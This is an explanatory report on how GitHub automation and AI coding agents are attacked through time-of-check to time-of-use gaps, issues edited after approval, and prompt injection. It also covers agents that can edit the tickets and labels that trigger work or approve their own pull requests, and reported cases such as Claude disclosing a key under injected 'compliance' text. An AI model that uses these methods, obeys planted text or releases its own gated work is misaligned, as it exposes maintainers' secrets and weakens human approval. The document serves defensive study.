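Some successful misuse may go unnoticed too. The Linux kernel testing project didn't know that its bot was getting past a check until Anthropic repaired the check and the reviews stopped. Finding misuse depends on whether the records survive and someone examines them. AWS searched its logs after CodeBreach. Kong could reconstruct the attack on it from GitHub's audit logs even though the attacker had deleted some of the workflow logs. A small project may not have the staff for such a search or access to all the records.

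To measure how common these faults are, someone has to choose a set of repositories in advance, examine all of them, and publish how many have the fault and how many don't.

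## Incidents in which approved work was changed after approval

In the previous incidents, the checks accepted somebody they should have rejected. A check can also identify the right person and still let the wrong work through, because the work can change before the system acts on it. This check-to-use gap also affected edited issues in Claude Code Action, and security researchers call it a time-of-check to time-of-use fault. Suppose Aisha reads a stranger's change to the invoice tool, finds nothing wrong and approves a test run. If the stranger replaces the change before the run fetches it, the project runs code that Aisha never saw. A stricter check on Aisha wouldn't help, because she is a maintainer and did approve a change.

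Researchers found all the faults described here, and none of their accounts reports a real attack that used one.

### "Safe to test" labels on outside code

A workflow can respond to a pull request through either of two GitHub events, pull_request and pull_request_target. With pull_request, the ordinary one, a run triggered by a change from an outsider's copy of the project (a fork) gets a read-only token and no secrets. With pull_request_target, the run gets access to the project's secrets and a more powerful token. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains that this is safe by default because the run uses only code from the project's main branch. The event suits chores such as labelling outsiders' pull requests. It becomes dangerous when a workflow's author makes the run fetch and execute the outsider's code, often because the tests need a password for a private service. Anyone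 with a GitHub account could then run code with access to the project's secrets.

Some projects add a label gate to prevent this. The workflow runs the outside code only if the pull request has a label such as "safe-to-test". Outsiders can't apply labels, so somebody in the project has to look at the change first.

The gate fails if the workflow fetches the code by its branch name. A branch name refers to the latest version, including any commits the outsider adds after the label. Each commit has an identifier that Git calculates from its contents, so a changed commit gets a different identifier. CodeQL, GitHub's tool for finding faults in code, has a rule that detects gates relying on branch names. GitHub gives the fault a severity of 7.5 and recommends fetching the code by its commit identifier. It recommends the same for deployment environments, where a person may have to approve a job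 before it can continue.

The commit identifier in a label event protects a pull request only against changes made after the label is added. GitHub Security Lab, the company's vulnerability research team, prefers label gates to approval by comment because the event for a new label contains the identifier of the latest commit, whereas a workflow that starts from a comment has to look it up. In its article on common workflow faults, GitHub Security Lab concluded that a label gate therefore leaves an attacker no time to change the pull request.

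GitHub Security Lab's advisory on the website of BeeWare, a Python project, expresses less confidence in this kind of gate. BeeWare's workflow ran after a maintainer applied the label "preview", and it fetched the code by its exact identifier. The Lab pointed out that an outsider could add a commit after the maintainer had read the change but before they applied the label, so the event would contain the identifier of a commit nobody had read. The advisory describes the gate as a temporary solution that is prone to human error. This is the better assessment, because a label event records which version was current when somebody applied the label, not which version they had read.

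It also matters who applies the label. In June 2026, Datadog Security Labs, the research team of a company that sells monitoring software, still recommended labels as an extra layer of protection, though it called them "not foolproof". It treated the label as a sign that someone with write access had reviewed the change. But on GitHub, someone with only the triage role, which doesn't include write access, can apply the label. That person may be good at sorting bug reports but unable to recognize a malicious build script.

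GitHub now discourages running outsiders' code with access to secrets at all. Its current guidance includes an example, marked as insecure, that fetches the code by its exact identifier and then runs the project's tests. The identifier ensures that the code stays the same, but that doesn't help if the code was malicious from the start. The restrictions GitHub added to its code-fetching tool in June also cover exact identifiers (GitHub, 2026), so the tool now rejects the settings in the label gate that CodeQL's documentation presents as correct. A project that follows CodeQL's example would have to turn the protection off with an option whose name includes the word "unsafe".

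GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) announced a broader restriction, under which public repositories would block the event from that date unless a policy explicitly allowed it. GitHub had originally planned this for November 2. It scheduled two trial periods of two hours each before the final date so that maintainers could find out which workflows would stop. Projects that depend on the event can still allow it for particular workflow files.

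*De-fanging dangerous triggers in GitHub Actions across an organization* (Fiedler and Larson, 2026) describes the Python Software Foundation's work to move its repositories off insecure triggers. Organisations on GitHub's paid plans can block these triggers everywhere with one policy, but those on the free plan have to change each repository separately. In mid-November the foundation was still moving a few repositories. Fiedler and Larson list several attacks that started from these triggers, including one in April 2026 in which an attacker's comment led to a malicious release of the Python package elementary-data. That workflow inserted the text of comments directly into a script, so the attacker didn't need a gap between check and use.

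GitHub's default block applies only to pull_request_target. Workflows triggered by a comment, or by a label or assignee on an issue, use different events and can have the same gap.

### Approval by comment at NVIDIA and Jupyter

NVIDIA used a bot called copy-pr-bot on its CUDA Quantum project. When a maintainer approved an outsider's pull request in a comment, the bot copied the code to a branch in NVIDIA's own repository, where automated tests could run on it. BoostSecurity's *Split-Second Side Doors* reports that the bot checked whether the commenter was allowed to approve. But the comment didn't identify a version of the code, and the bot copied whichever version was current when it carried out the request.

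The copying made this fault more serious. GitHub treats code on a project's own branches as trusted, and it partly protects those branches by preventing a run's ordinary token from adding or changing workflow files. NVIDIA's bot had broader permissions that let it do both. An outsider who exploited the gap could have added a workflow to the repository and used it to read the project's secrets. The project already required a maintainer's approval before outsiders' tests could run, and that setting had been enough to address an earlier report from BoostSecurity. It didn't help here because the maintainer's approval triggered the bot.

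BoostSecurity confirmed the fault in a test environment and reported it on April 2, 2025. By May 1, NVIDIA had fixed it by requiring the approval comment to include the commit's identifier.

Other projects tried to catch changes made after approval by comparing times. GitHub's Branch Deploy tool lets a maintainer deploy a pull request by commenting on it. The tool checked that the commenter had write access, and it stopped if the latest commit was dated after the comment. GitHub Security Lab found that the tool relied on the date stored in the commit, which the commit's author can set to anything. The Lab reported the fault on January 30, 2025, and on March 14 a new version of the tool added a confirmation step. Repositories that had turned on the optional requirement for an approving review were already protected, because a new commit cancelled the approval and the tool then refused to deploy.

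Jupyter Notebook, a popular program for writing and running code in a web browser, used a better source for the time but read it incorrectly. Its maintainers could post a comment to start a workflow that updated the project's reference screenshots. In 2024, after a researcher reported a check-to-use gap, the project added a step that compared the time of the comment with the time GitHub recorded for the last push. The step looked in the wrong part of GitHub's response and got an empty value, so it skipped the comparison and let the run continue.

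Engineers say that such a check "fails open", because the run went ahead despite the mistake, with permission to change the project's code. If the check had failed closed, the workflow would have stopped working and somebody would have noticed the first time they used it. According to BoostSecurity, the researcher who had reported the original gap and people at GitHub Security Lab reviewed the repair. Reading the code evidently wasn't enough to catch the mistake, but a test with a commit pushed after the comment would have exposed it, because the run would have continued when it should have stopped.

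BoostSecurity reported the fault on July 31, 2025, through the Python Software Foundation, but the report didn't reach the Jupyter Foundation until August 18. On November 5, the project disabled the workflow pending a rewrite. A Google repository for a Jupyter plugin had inherited the same faulty check. Google fixed the check within a day of the report and found that the repository's workflow had never run.

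### Dependabot's own build

The dependabot-core repository, which contains the code for GitHub's Dependabot, had a stricter gate than the projects above. Maintainers approved an outsider's pull request through GitHub's normal review and then started a build by hand. Any new code cancelled the approval. The workflow's first job checked that the pull request was still approved, and a later job fetched the code.

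The later job fetched the latest version without checking the approval again. If an outsider added code between the two jobs, GitHub would cancel the approval, but the build would continue with the new code. The build produced the containers (packaged environments) that Dependabot runs in. A malicious version could have exposed the private source code of GitHub customers who use the bot.

A researcher reported this on January 1, 2025, and GitHub fixed it two days later. The workflow now gets the approval and the identifier of the latest commit in a single query. After it fetches the code, it compares identifiers and stops if they differ.

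### The issue that Copilot read

All of these projects could have identified the approved code by its commit. The event that starts an agent contains no such identifier for an issue's text, which the issue's author can edit at any time. BoostSecurity examined Copilot's coding agent soon after its launch in May 2025 and found that the agent read an issue's text shortly after a maintainer assigned the issue, without checking whether the author had edited the text since the assignment. Even if Aisha had read all of Lena's report before assigning it, Copilot could still have received different instructions.

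A careful maintainer or a filter may find hidden text in an issue before it is approved, but neither can find an instruction that is added after approval. At the time, Copilot could also create workflow files on its own branch. As with NVIDIA's bot, an outsider who added instructions after approval could have obtained the project's secrets.

BoostSecurity reported the flaw on June 3, 2025. The next day, GitHub marked the report as a duplicate of an earlier one. On November 10, GitHub confirmed that it had since fixed the flaw. BoostSecurity doesn't describe the fix, though its analysis implies that the agent should have rejected any edit made after the assignment. Anthropic chose that rule for Claude Code Action after RyotaK found a similar flaw there.

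### A triager's influence on a maintainer's run

Anthropic's rule works only if the action has the correct time for the trigger. Version 1.0.185 of Claude Code Action could get that time wrong when the trigger was a label on an issue. Jha describes the fault in *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run*, and Sood also describes it. Both write for CodeAnt AI, which sells code review and security testing and so has an interest in such findings, but Anthropic confirmed this one.

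When somebody applies the label, the action checks whether that person has the write access required to start Claude. It also selects which comments Claude may read, and it is supposed to leave out any that were written or edited after the label was applied. The action used the event that started the run to check access, but to filter comments it used the most recent event in the issue's history with the same label, no matter who caused it.

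The event that started a run and the event that set its cut-off time could be different. Marek still couldn't start Claude with a label of his own, but if a newer event from him appeared in the history after Aisha had started a run, her run could take its cut-off time from his event. Claude would then read comments posted after Aisha's approval, including Marek's, during a run that could change and push code.

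CodeAnt's researchers tested this with matched cases, most of which differed from the successful one in only one way. In each case, a comment arrived after the maintainer had applied the label.

| Case | May the run start? | Whose event sets the cut-off? | Does the late comment reach Claude? | Does its content reach the repository? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The triager tries to start Claude directly | No | – | – | No |
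| Only the maintainer's label event exists | Yes | Maintainer's | No | No |
| A later event involves a different label | Yes | Maintainer's | No | No |
| A later event by the triager involves the same label | Yes | Triager's | Yes | Yes |
| The same, but the cut-off must come from the maintainer's event | Yes | Maintainer's | No | No |

The positive and negative cases gave the same results in three consecutive runs. Comparing the last two rows is the most informative, because the triager did the same thing in both and only the action's rule changed.

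The late comment contained a value and no instructions. The maintainer had asked Claude to copy the latest such value from the discussion into a file, and Claude did exactly that. A model that resisted every prompt injection would therefore still have copied the value.

The test was artificial in other ways. The researchers used simulated GitHub responses, a local repository and fake credentials, and all traffic to the model stayed on their own machine. They also chose a task in which the comment was bound to matter. The test shows that the action admitted the comment, but a late comment might make no difference to an ordinary bug fix.

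Anthropic rated the flaw 7.5, or high. Jha explains that it wasn't rated critical because it required a workflow that a label could start, a collaborator with the triage role, time to act before the run read the discussion, and a task that the comment could affect. Many projects would meet the first two conditions, since both are normal ways to use GitHub. The triager could influence the content of the request, which the access matrix doesn't cover.

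CodeAnt reported the flaw on August 5, 2026, and Anthropic confirmed it on August 13. By August 24, there was still no confirmed fixed version. Anyone who starts Claude with a label should check with Anthropic which version, if any, contains a fix.

In the meantime, Jha advises projects to let only people with write access apply the label. That is difficult on GitHub because the triage role lets people apply any label in a repository. A project would have to take the role away from people who need it for other work, or start Claude in another way. A maintainer's comment would be a better trigger because the event for a new comment already includes the time, so the action wouldn't need to search for it. Jha also advises reviewing the output of a label-triggered run before any other automated system uses it.

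### A maintainer who lifts the protection

Someone with more power than a triager can change the rules instead of the work. SLSA is a set of standards for protecting software against tampering. Its source-tool produces signed evidence of how a project handled its code, for example that branch protection was on when a change entered the main version. To certify this, the tool relied on the time GitHub reported for the last change to the protection rules.

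BoostSecurity found that GitHub didn't update that time if a maintainer briefly switched the protection off and then on again, which requires admin access. An admin could have added code without the required review while the protection was off, and source-tool would still have certified that it was in force. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line AI agent, had described the fault to the researcher, who found that it was real while trying to prove that the agent had invented it.

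BoostSecurity reported the finding on June 27, 2025, and by July 21 GitHub had corrected the recorded time. GitHub had to make the correction because source-tool had no other way to detect the change. The case also shows a limit of the earlier repairs. Branch Deploy was safe in repositories that cancelled old approvals, but an administrator with the power to switch off that rule can remove the protection. A project can't prevent this without taking that power away from its administrators, but it can keep a complete record of rule changes and have someone other than the administrators read it.

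### Tying the approval to what was approved

The most reliable fix is to tie each approval to an exact version of the code, as NVIDIA did. The system can then act on that version or refuse, however quickly an outsider changes the code.

BoostSecurity prefers to use GitHub's reviews for this. When somebody submits a review, the event includes their comment and the identifier of the commit they were viewing. Using that identifier would also close the gap in BeeWare's gate, where the label could apply to a newer commit than the one the maintainer had read. However, BoostSecurity doesn't mention that when a review of an outsider's pull request starts a run, GitHub gives the run a read-only token and no secrets, as it does under the ordinary pull_request event. A project whose tests need secrets would have to start a second, more powerful workflow and pass the identifier to it. GitHub warns that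 a workflow should treat files from another workflow as untrusted, because an outsider may have written them. For such a project, NVIDIA's comment is simpler, as long as maintainers copy the identifier from the version they read.

An agent that works from an issue needs an equivalent for text. It could receive a copy saved at the moment of assignment, or it could leave out anything edited since. The second option depends on having the right time, and Jha mainly recommends taking the time and the approver from the same event. If a program has to search the history, it should at least accept only an event with the same actor. Jha doesn't consider that sufficient because one person can, for example, apply a label twice, and the second event would have the right actor but the wrong time.

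The data for any of these checks can be missing or ambiguous. Jupyter's workflow should have stopped when it found no push time, and Jha recommends that Claude Code Action stop when more than one event could be the right one. Stopping will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, but a maintainer can restart the run, which is better than risking the leak of a secret that can't be taken back.

A project that uses a label gate should also remove the label whenever the code changes. Otherwise the label stays on the pull request, and a workflow that checks only for its presence will treat every later version as approved. Removing the label can't replace an exact identifier, because it happens after the new code has arrived, when a run may already have started. In dependabot-core, GitHub cancelled outdated approvals as it should have, but the build had already passed the check.

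Further protections limit the damage if a check fails. BoostSecurity recommends removing a bot's permission to change workflow files unless the bot needs it, and setting a rule that only administrators can change them. It also recommends storing important secrets in an environment that requires a person's approval before a job can use them. According to CodeQL's rule, that approval needs to apply to an exact commit too, because otherwise the code could still be changed after it is approved.

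### The cost of approving again

Approval of an exact version expires as soon as the work changes. Suppose a contributor responds to a review with six small commits, and the project's tests need secrets. If the project tests each commit, a maintainer has to read and approve the code six times, even if one commit only corrects a spelling mistake. The system can't waive approval for harmless changes, because deciding which changes are harmless is the maintainer's job.

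Maintainers who get many such requests may start approving them without reading the code. Each approval would still match the code exactly but would no longer be evidence that anyone had examined it. Asking less often can help. GitHub suggests separating work that handles outside code from work that uses secrets. Ordinary tests can then run on every commit without secrets, and a maintainer approves the remaining tests once, when the change is nearly ready to merge. However, the project finds some faults later.

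Keeping later edits from the agent usually causes less trouble with issues. If Lena adds a useful detail to her report after Aisha has assigned it to the agent, the agent won't see the addition, and Aisha has to pass it on or start the agent again. This minor inconvenience is much better than letting Lena change the instructions for a run that Aisha has already approved.

As with trigger labels, projects can be less strict when a run can do nothing significant except propose a change. In 2025, Copilot was officially limited to proposing changes, but a workflow file on its branch could have run before anyone reviewed the proposal. Runs that have access to secrets, publish software or change workflow files justify a new approval for every version.

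## Agents that can edit the tickets and labels that direct them

Marek could influence a maintainer's run because his role let him set a label, and an agent can have the same power. Suppose the invoice project has one agent that sorts and labels new issues but cannot change code, and a second that can change code and starts when an issue is labeled "fix". The sorting agent can then cause code changes by applying that label. An agent that can both set labels and change code can use the label to start another run of itself.

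### One ticket through Symphony

Symphony, OpenAI's design for running Codex from a tracker, relies on agents being able to edit the tickets that direct them. The service itself only reads the tracker, Linear. Kotliarskyi and colleagues specify that the agents usually make the changes to a ticket, including its status, comments and links to pull requests.

The specification leaves most of the procedure to each team. One published example is the instruction file in *opensymphony 1.3.3*, an independent version of Symphony written in Rust. Suppose the invoice project moves its tickets to Linear and adopts those instructions.

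Aisha writes a ticket called "Large exports time out" and moves it to "Todo". Symphony starts an agent, which moves the ticket to "In Progress", fixes the fault and opens a pull request. While working on the fix, the agent finds that an outdated date library slows down every export. Replacing the library is outside the ticket, so the agent files a second ticket in "Backlog" and links the two. It then moves the first ticket to "Human Review" and keeps checking for comments. If somebody asks for a change or a required test fails, the agent moves the ticket to "Rework" and continues. Tomás approves the change and moves the ticket to "Merging". The agent follows the project's merge procedure and marks the ticket "Done". Later, Aisha moves the second ticket to "Todo", and Symphony starts another agent.

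| Step | Who does it here | Human decision |
|---|---|---|
| The first ticket moves to "Todo" | Aisha | Optional, since Symphony doesn't check who moved it |
| Work starts | Symphony | Absent |
| The ticket moves to "In Progress" and then "Human Review" | The agent | Absent |
| A follow-up ticket appears in "Backlog" | The agent | Absent |
| The ticket moves to "Merging" | Tomás | The instructions require one, but Symphony doesn't enforce it |
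| The change enters the main version | The agent | Required only if the code host demands an approving review |
| The ticket moves to "Done" | The agent | Absent |
| The follow-up moves to "Todo" | Aisha | The instructions require one, but Symphony doesn't enforce it |

Under the instructions, agents must leave tickets in "Backlog" alone until a person moves them. Under these settings, Symphony partly enforces this rule by never starting an agent on a "Backlog" ticket. But agents need a Linear key for their other updates, and that key presumably also lets them move tickets to "Todo". An agent that misread the instruction could therefore move a ticket there and start another agent. It could presumably move a ticket to "Merging" too. The firmest human decision is therefore made outside the tracker, under the code host's rule about approving reviews, if the project has one.

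An agent's edits can also start or prolong work in less obvious ways. An agent that leaves its ticket in "In Progress" gets more turns and then another session, and the specification has no setting that limits the number of sessions. Because "Cancelled" and "Duplicate" both count as finished statuses, an agent that closes one ticket as a duplicate may allow work to start on another ticket that was waiting for it.

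The agents also edit the repository that holds WORKFLOW.md, so one of their pull requests could add "Backlog" to the list of statuses that start an agent. Once that change reached the copy that Symphony reads, follow-up work would start without the pause. Reviewers should examine such a change as carefully as a new permission.

OpenAI may review agent-created tickets less than some accounts suggest. According to InfoQ's *OpenAI Open-Sources Symphony, a SPEC.md for Autonomous Coding Agent Orchestration* (2026), a human developer reviews these tickets before Symphony assigns them. In the English version of OpenAI's post, *An open-source spec for Codex orchestration*, Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock (2026) write that the team can evaluate and schedule the tickets later, that agents pick up many of them, and that people oversee the process. They don't describe a check on each ticket.

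For large projects, an agent first writes a plan. Once the team approves it, the agent divides the work into a tree of tickets, some of which have to wait for others. The team has not necessarily approved the tickets, which could differ from the plan, much as a commit added after a review can differ from the code the maintainer read.

### Why teams let agents file work

An agent that finds a second fault and can't file a ticket has to ignore the fault or fix it in the same pull request. Fixing it there makes the change longer and harder to review. The instructions in *opensymphony 1.3.3* therefore tell agents to file a separate ticket instead of expanding the current one. If work on the new ticket waits for a person's approval, the team can also reject it before an agent spends time on it.

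GitHub seems to regard filing a ticket as a modest power. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, an agentic workflow may create one issue per run even if its author lists no permitted outputs. Authors can raise the limit and can also have GitHub drop issues with near-identical titles, close old issues automatically, or collect a day's findings in one issue. Each issue contains a hidden marker that identifies the workflow, so a maintainer can search for everything it filed. These settings keep a tracker readable, but someone still has to decide which issues to work on.

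Kotliarskyi and colleagues also cite the low cost of a wrong attempt, which they put at "near zero". That is fair for the engineer's time in starting it, but they leave out the computing bill and the time someone spends reading the result. They also assume that a wrong attempt produces nothing worse than a bad pull request.

When the team switched to assigning work by ticket, it lost the ability to correct an agent midway, and some results completely missed the point. The team added tests and improved the documentation so that later attempts would succeed. Engineers still work directly with Codex on ambiguous problems and work that needs strong judgement.

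OpenAI's team has become more permissive about what its agents may do. Early versions of Symphony let Codex edit code but left steps such as pushing changes and running tests to ordinary program code. Kotliarskyi and colleagues found this too restrictive and gave the agents tools for working with GitHub directly. Agents now respond to review comments and can close old pull requests when asked. The team prefers to give an agent an objective rather than a fixed series of steps, which makes it harder to say in advance which tickets the agent should be able to change.

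### Suggestions, reasons and confidence levels

In July 2026, GitHub released a public preview of controls for agents that edit issues. The controls cover closing issues and changing their labels, custom fields, types and assignees, and they work with both agentic workflows and Copilot's automations. An agent gives a reason for each change, and GitHub records the reason even if nobody reviews the change. The agent also rates its confidence as high, medium or low. GitHub applies high-confidence changes immediately and holds the others as suggestions, which a person can accept or decline in a panel on the issue. Repository administrators can change the threshold.

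Suppose an agent sorts Lena's report about the missing row. It suggests "bug" with high confidence, and GitHub applies the label. It is less confident about "export", because the fault might be in the spreadsheet program, so Marek has to review that label before GitHub applies it.

GitHub designed the feature to save people's attention. A person would have to read every change to find the doubtful ones, so the agent makes the first selection. This works if the agent is usually right when it is confident, but GitHub's announcement gives no figures on that.

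Even accurate confidence ratings would be a poor guide for trigger fields, because they measure whether a label fits the issue, while the project needs to know who authorised the work. A "fix" label may describe Lena's report perfectly and still start a coding agent that no maintainer asked for. Assigning an issue to an agent can also carry a rating, so the same problem applies there.

GitHub calls the approvals "a workflow convenience, not a security control". An agent with permission to change issues can apply a change directly, and GitHub's servers will accept it. Whether the agent suggests the change instead depends on the project's instructions and on whether the agent follows them. A prompt injection that makes an agent choose the wrong label could also make it apply that label without suggesting it first.

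A project that needs a real barrier must take the permission away from the agent, as safe outputs do in agentic workflows. The workflow's author can require a reason and a confidence level with each request. For labels, the author can also restrict the values the agent may send. The author could apparently use this to accept labels only as suggestions, although GitHub doesn't describe that use.

### Barriers to starting and approving one's own work

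An agentic workflow can assign Copilot to an issue or open a new Copilot session, but the run's ordinary token doesn't allow this. According to GitHub's *Copilot Cloud Agent*, someone must create a personal access token and store it as a secret. By default, a run can make only one assignment, and only on the issue or pull request that started it. A workflow's author can also set it to assign every issue it creates to Copilot, which removes the pause between filing a ticket and starting work on it.

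Because of the separate token, a project is unlikely to connect its agents by accident. But the token needs write access to code, issues, pull requests and workflow runs, far more than the power to assign an issue. If the project stores the token under a name that GitHub recognises, the workflow file doesn't have to mention it, so a reviewer has to look for the permitted outputs instead. GitHub presumably records the token's owner as the person who asked for the work, even if the owner has never seen the ticket. The default limit applies to each run separately, so even one assignment per run allows an endless chain if Copilot's work leads to an event that starts the workflow again.

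GitHub's rule that a workflow's ordinary token starts no further runs can break such chains. GitHub's *Triggering a workflow* lists two exceptions:

- **Dispatch events.** These are explicit requests to start a workflow, and they always work.
- **Some pull request events.** When a run opens, updates or reopens a pull request, GitHub creates the resulting workflow runs but holds them until somebody with write access approves them.

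Labels are not among the exceptions, even on a pull request. If the project uses an app token or a personal token instead, the runs for a new pull request start without approval.

Agentic workflows can use the exceptions. If the workflow's author permits it, an agent can request dispatches to other workflows, up to three per run by default. GitHub also lists an output that approves a pending run. An author who enables it may be letting an agent release runs that GitHub was holding for a person to approve. Projects have a reason to want this because waiting is slow, and GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) gives the same reason for letting administrators turn off the hold on Copilot's own test runs.

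The token rule also applies only to workflows that respond to events. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says human attention is the bottleneck*, outside developers have adapted Symphony to run Claude Code from GitHub's issues. If their version checks the tracker at intervals, as Symphony does, it will find a changed label regardless of which token was used to change it.

People who write agentic workflows can block labels whose names match a pattern. GitHub's example is names beginning with "~", which projects often use for labels that start workflows. GitHub checks the blocked patterns before the permitted ones, so a label that matches both stays blocked. This rule, unlike a suggestion, holds even if somebody has misled the agent.

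The invoice project should block both "fix" and "safe-for-agent", the label that raises a stranger's text to "approved" under integrity filtering. Authors should also restrict which labels an agent can remove, because an agent with permission to remove labels can by default remove any of them, including "needs-security-review". Authors can limit an agent's edits to issues that already have a certain label, but this achieves nothing if the agent can add that label itself.

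GitHub doesn't count Aisha's approval of a change she asked Copilot to make, but in agentic workflows, an agent with permission to submit reviews can approve a pull request unless the workflow's author rules that out. GitHub recommends allowing only comments, mainly so that an automated review can't leave a pull request blocked, which also prevents approvals. An experimental output also lets an agent merge pull requests that meet the project's conditions. A project could let separate workflows open, approve and merge pull requests, and its rules about approving reviews would then determine whether a person had to take part.

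An agent can also weaken a review by leaving a label off. The instructions in *opensymphony 1.3.3* tell the agent to add "review-this" after it updates a pull request. That label prompts an AI reviewer to examine the new commits. If the agent forgets to add it, the reviewer may never see them. Starting the reviewer automatically on every new commit would cost more but wouldn't depend on the agent whose work is under review.

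### Documented cases of agents going beyond their task

The clearest example from everyday use comes from OpenAI, where Kotliarskyi and colleagues report that their agents often notice improvements outside the current task and file tickets for them. Nobody asks for the individual tickets, but the team wants the agents to file them, so this is delegation and not a breach.

In other cases, an outsider could mislead the agent. In the GitLost demonstration, an agent went well beyond its task, but it posted a comment and didn't change a ticket field. RyotaK's findings on Claude Code Action are closer to an agent editing the tickets that direct it, because one misled run could have edited the issue that a second run trusted. That edit would have changed the issue's text, not its fields, and RyotaK found the problem through research, not from an attack. Cline's case involved a real project, but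 the public evidence doesn't show the triage agent changing a label or an assignee to start other work.

None of these accounts describes an agent changing a ticket field to give itself more work or power, or approving its own change, without someone misleading it. But there are too few accounts to show that this hasn't happened, and they don't include system cards, the reports in which developers describe how a new model behaved in testing.

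Such a change could easily go unnoticed, especially when Symphony's agents share one Linear account. Symphony's logging rules require each entry about a ticket to identify it, but they don't require a record of every change an agent makes in Linear. A team that wants to detect self-assigned work would have to log those changes itself.

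## Tests of models and scans of repositories

An agent that works from tickets sometimes has to judge whether text belongs to its job. Suppose Aisha assigns Lena's report to a coding agent, and the report also asks for a change to the release script. Checking who started the run won't help, because Aisha was allowed to start it. Model developers have published rules for this situation, and researchers have tested whether models can handle it. Other studies have counted the public workflows that an outsider could exploit.

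### Whose words a model should follow

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (version of October 27, 2025), a public document describing the behaviour the company wants from its models, ranks instructions by source. Rules that nobody can override come first, followed by OpenAI's system messages, instructions from the developer who built the application, instructions from the user, and weak defaults. Quoted text, attached files and tool outputs come last and have "no authority by default", so the model should treat any instruction it finds there as information.

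The same bug report can therefore have different authority depending on how the application passes it to the model.

| How Lena's report reaches the model | Authority of instructions in it |
|---|---|
| The model fetches the issue with a tool | None |
| The application puts it in a block marked as untrusted, or in quotation marks | None |
| The application pastes it as plain text into the user's message | The user's, unless the model works out that somebody else wrote it |
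| The application pastes it as plain text into the developer's message | The developer's, with the same exception |

In Symphony, text that a stranger writes in a ticket could have the same authority as the instruction template unless the template marks the ticket as quoted material. OpenAI advises developers to mark untrusted text because planted instructions can otherwise be extremely difficult for the model to distinguish from the developer's own.

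The application gives each message to the model a role, such as "user" or "tool". The message format has no field for the ticket's author or for the person who applied a label, so the model can get that information only if the application includes it in the text or provides a tool for looking it up.

OpenAI lets people delegate authority to text in files and tickets, even implicitly, because a coding agent that ignored all such text would be useless. For example, someone who asks for a new feature expects the agent to follow the project's README. The agent should ignore instructions that are clearly unrelated to the task and follow those that are clearly intended and low in risk. If an instruction might be intended but could have serious side effects, the agent should ask. Otherwise it should make its best guess and state the assumption prominently.

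By these rules, the agent should restore Lena's missing row and ask Aisha about the release script. But an unattended agent may have nobody to ask, and in Symphony's high-trust example, asking a question counts as a failed run.

Delegation can also be partial. In one of OpenAI's examples, a shop lets its assistant follow a customer's preferences on style only. The assistant should use the customer's preferred closing line but ignore the demand for free shipping. A maintainer could similarly let a bug report determine which fault to fix but not which permissions or release files to change. In another example, which resembles a triage agent's work, a spam filter receives a comment with a note to language models that it isn't spam. The filter should still mark it as spam.

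On October 29, 2026, OpenAI announced a revised Model Spec in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The new version is organised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with the previous version and found the ranking of instructions "fundamentally unchanged". He notes a new rule that the model should not get around a restriction through delegation or indirect action. This rule would cover a sorting agent that is not allowed to change code but applies the "fix" label so that another agent will.

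Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German trade article, gives one example that does resemble a difficult ticket. An agent that pays invoices automatically should ask before it pays one with changed bank details. The request looks routine and the agent has permission to pay, but the bank details have changed since the user gave that permission.

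Anthropic relies more on judgement than on ranks. In *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), the company says it hopes Claude will understand its situation well enough to construct any rules Anthropic might write. The document still says that if a user shares an email containing instructions, Claude should take their presence into account but shouldn't obey them as though the user had given them.

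Anthropic also says that when an agent passes on an approval it had no authority to give, Claude should treat the message as a report that somebody approved. Claude should check such reports against other information before doing anything harmful or irreversible. A comment from the sorting agent that "Aisha has approved this" would therefore be a reason to look for Aisha's approval in the issue's history.

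Both companies are describing the behaviour they want. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI explains that it usually aims for behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models. Training can lag behind a new rule or accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, and it can't cover every situation. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in new situations. OpenAI released a test suite that covers as many of its rules as possible with a small number of examples, and it reports broad improvement from older models to newer ones. Such a suite can show that a model misunderstands a rule, but it provides little evidence of how the model copes with a persistent attacker.

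### Planted instructions in controlled tests

In most tests of prompt injection, researchers give an agent an ordinary task, plant an instruction for a different task in something the agent will read, and record whether the agent carries out the planted task. Many also record whether it still finishes the ordinary task, since an agent that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

Later tests followed the pattern of *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang, Balunović and colleagues, 2024), which has 97 tasks in settings such as email, banking and travel, and 629 security test cases. The models of the time completed fewer than 66% of the tasks even without an attack. Attacks succeeded against the best agents in fewer than 25% of cases, and adding a separate program to detect attacks reduced this to 8%. These results are too old to measure what current models do, and the researchers hadn't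 tailored the attacks to the defence.

Attacks succeed far more often when they are tailored to the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences against prompt injection or jailbreaks (attempts to make a model break its own rules). For most of these defences, the original papers had reported almost no successful attacks. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

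Repeated attempts also help the attacker. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it published results on a set of strong attacks from the security company Gray Swan. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of a hundred attempts would almost certainly succeed (1 − 0.953^100 ≈ 99%), so the model evidently resisted some kinds of attack much better than others. Opus 4.5 is no longer a current model, but an outsider can still open ten issues on a public tracker, so the success rate for one attempt understates the risk.

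Stronger protection can reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of a system that tracks where data came from and enforces rules outside the model. The system completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an undefended system. That is a modest loss for protection that doesn't rely on the model recognising an attack, but it was measured on tasks such as email and travel booking and may be different for code.

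Microsoft's threat researchers tested something closer to a ticket. They ran Claude Code Action in a lab repository where people without write access could start it, and gave it text of the kind an issue might contain. The text presented the theft of a key as routine compliance work. Claude read the key and disclosed it in a form that GitHub's scanner for leaked secrets missed. Anthropic had protected secrets from the commands Claude ran, but not from Claude's file-reading tool. Microsoft reported the flaw on April 29, 2026, and Anthropic mitigated it on May 5.

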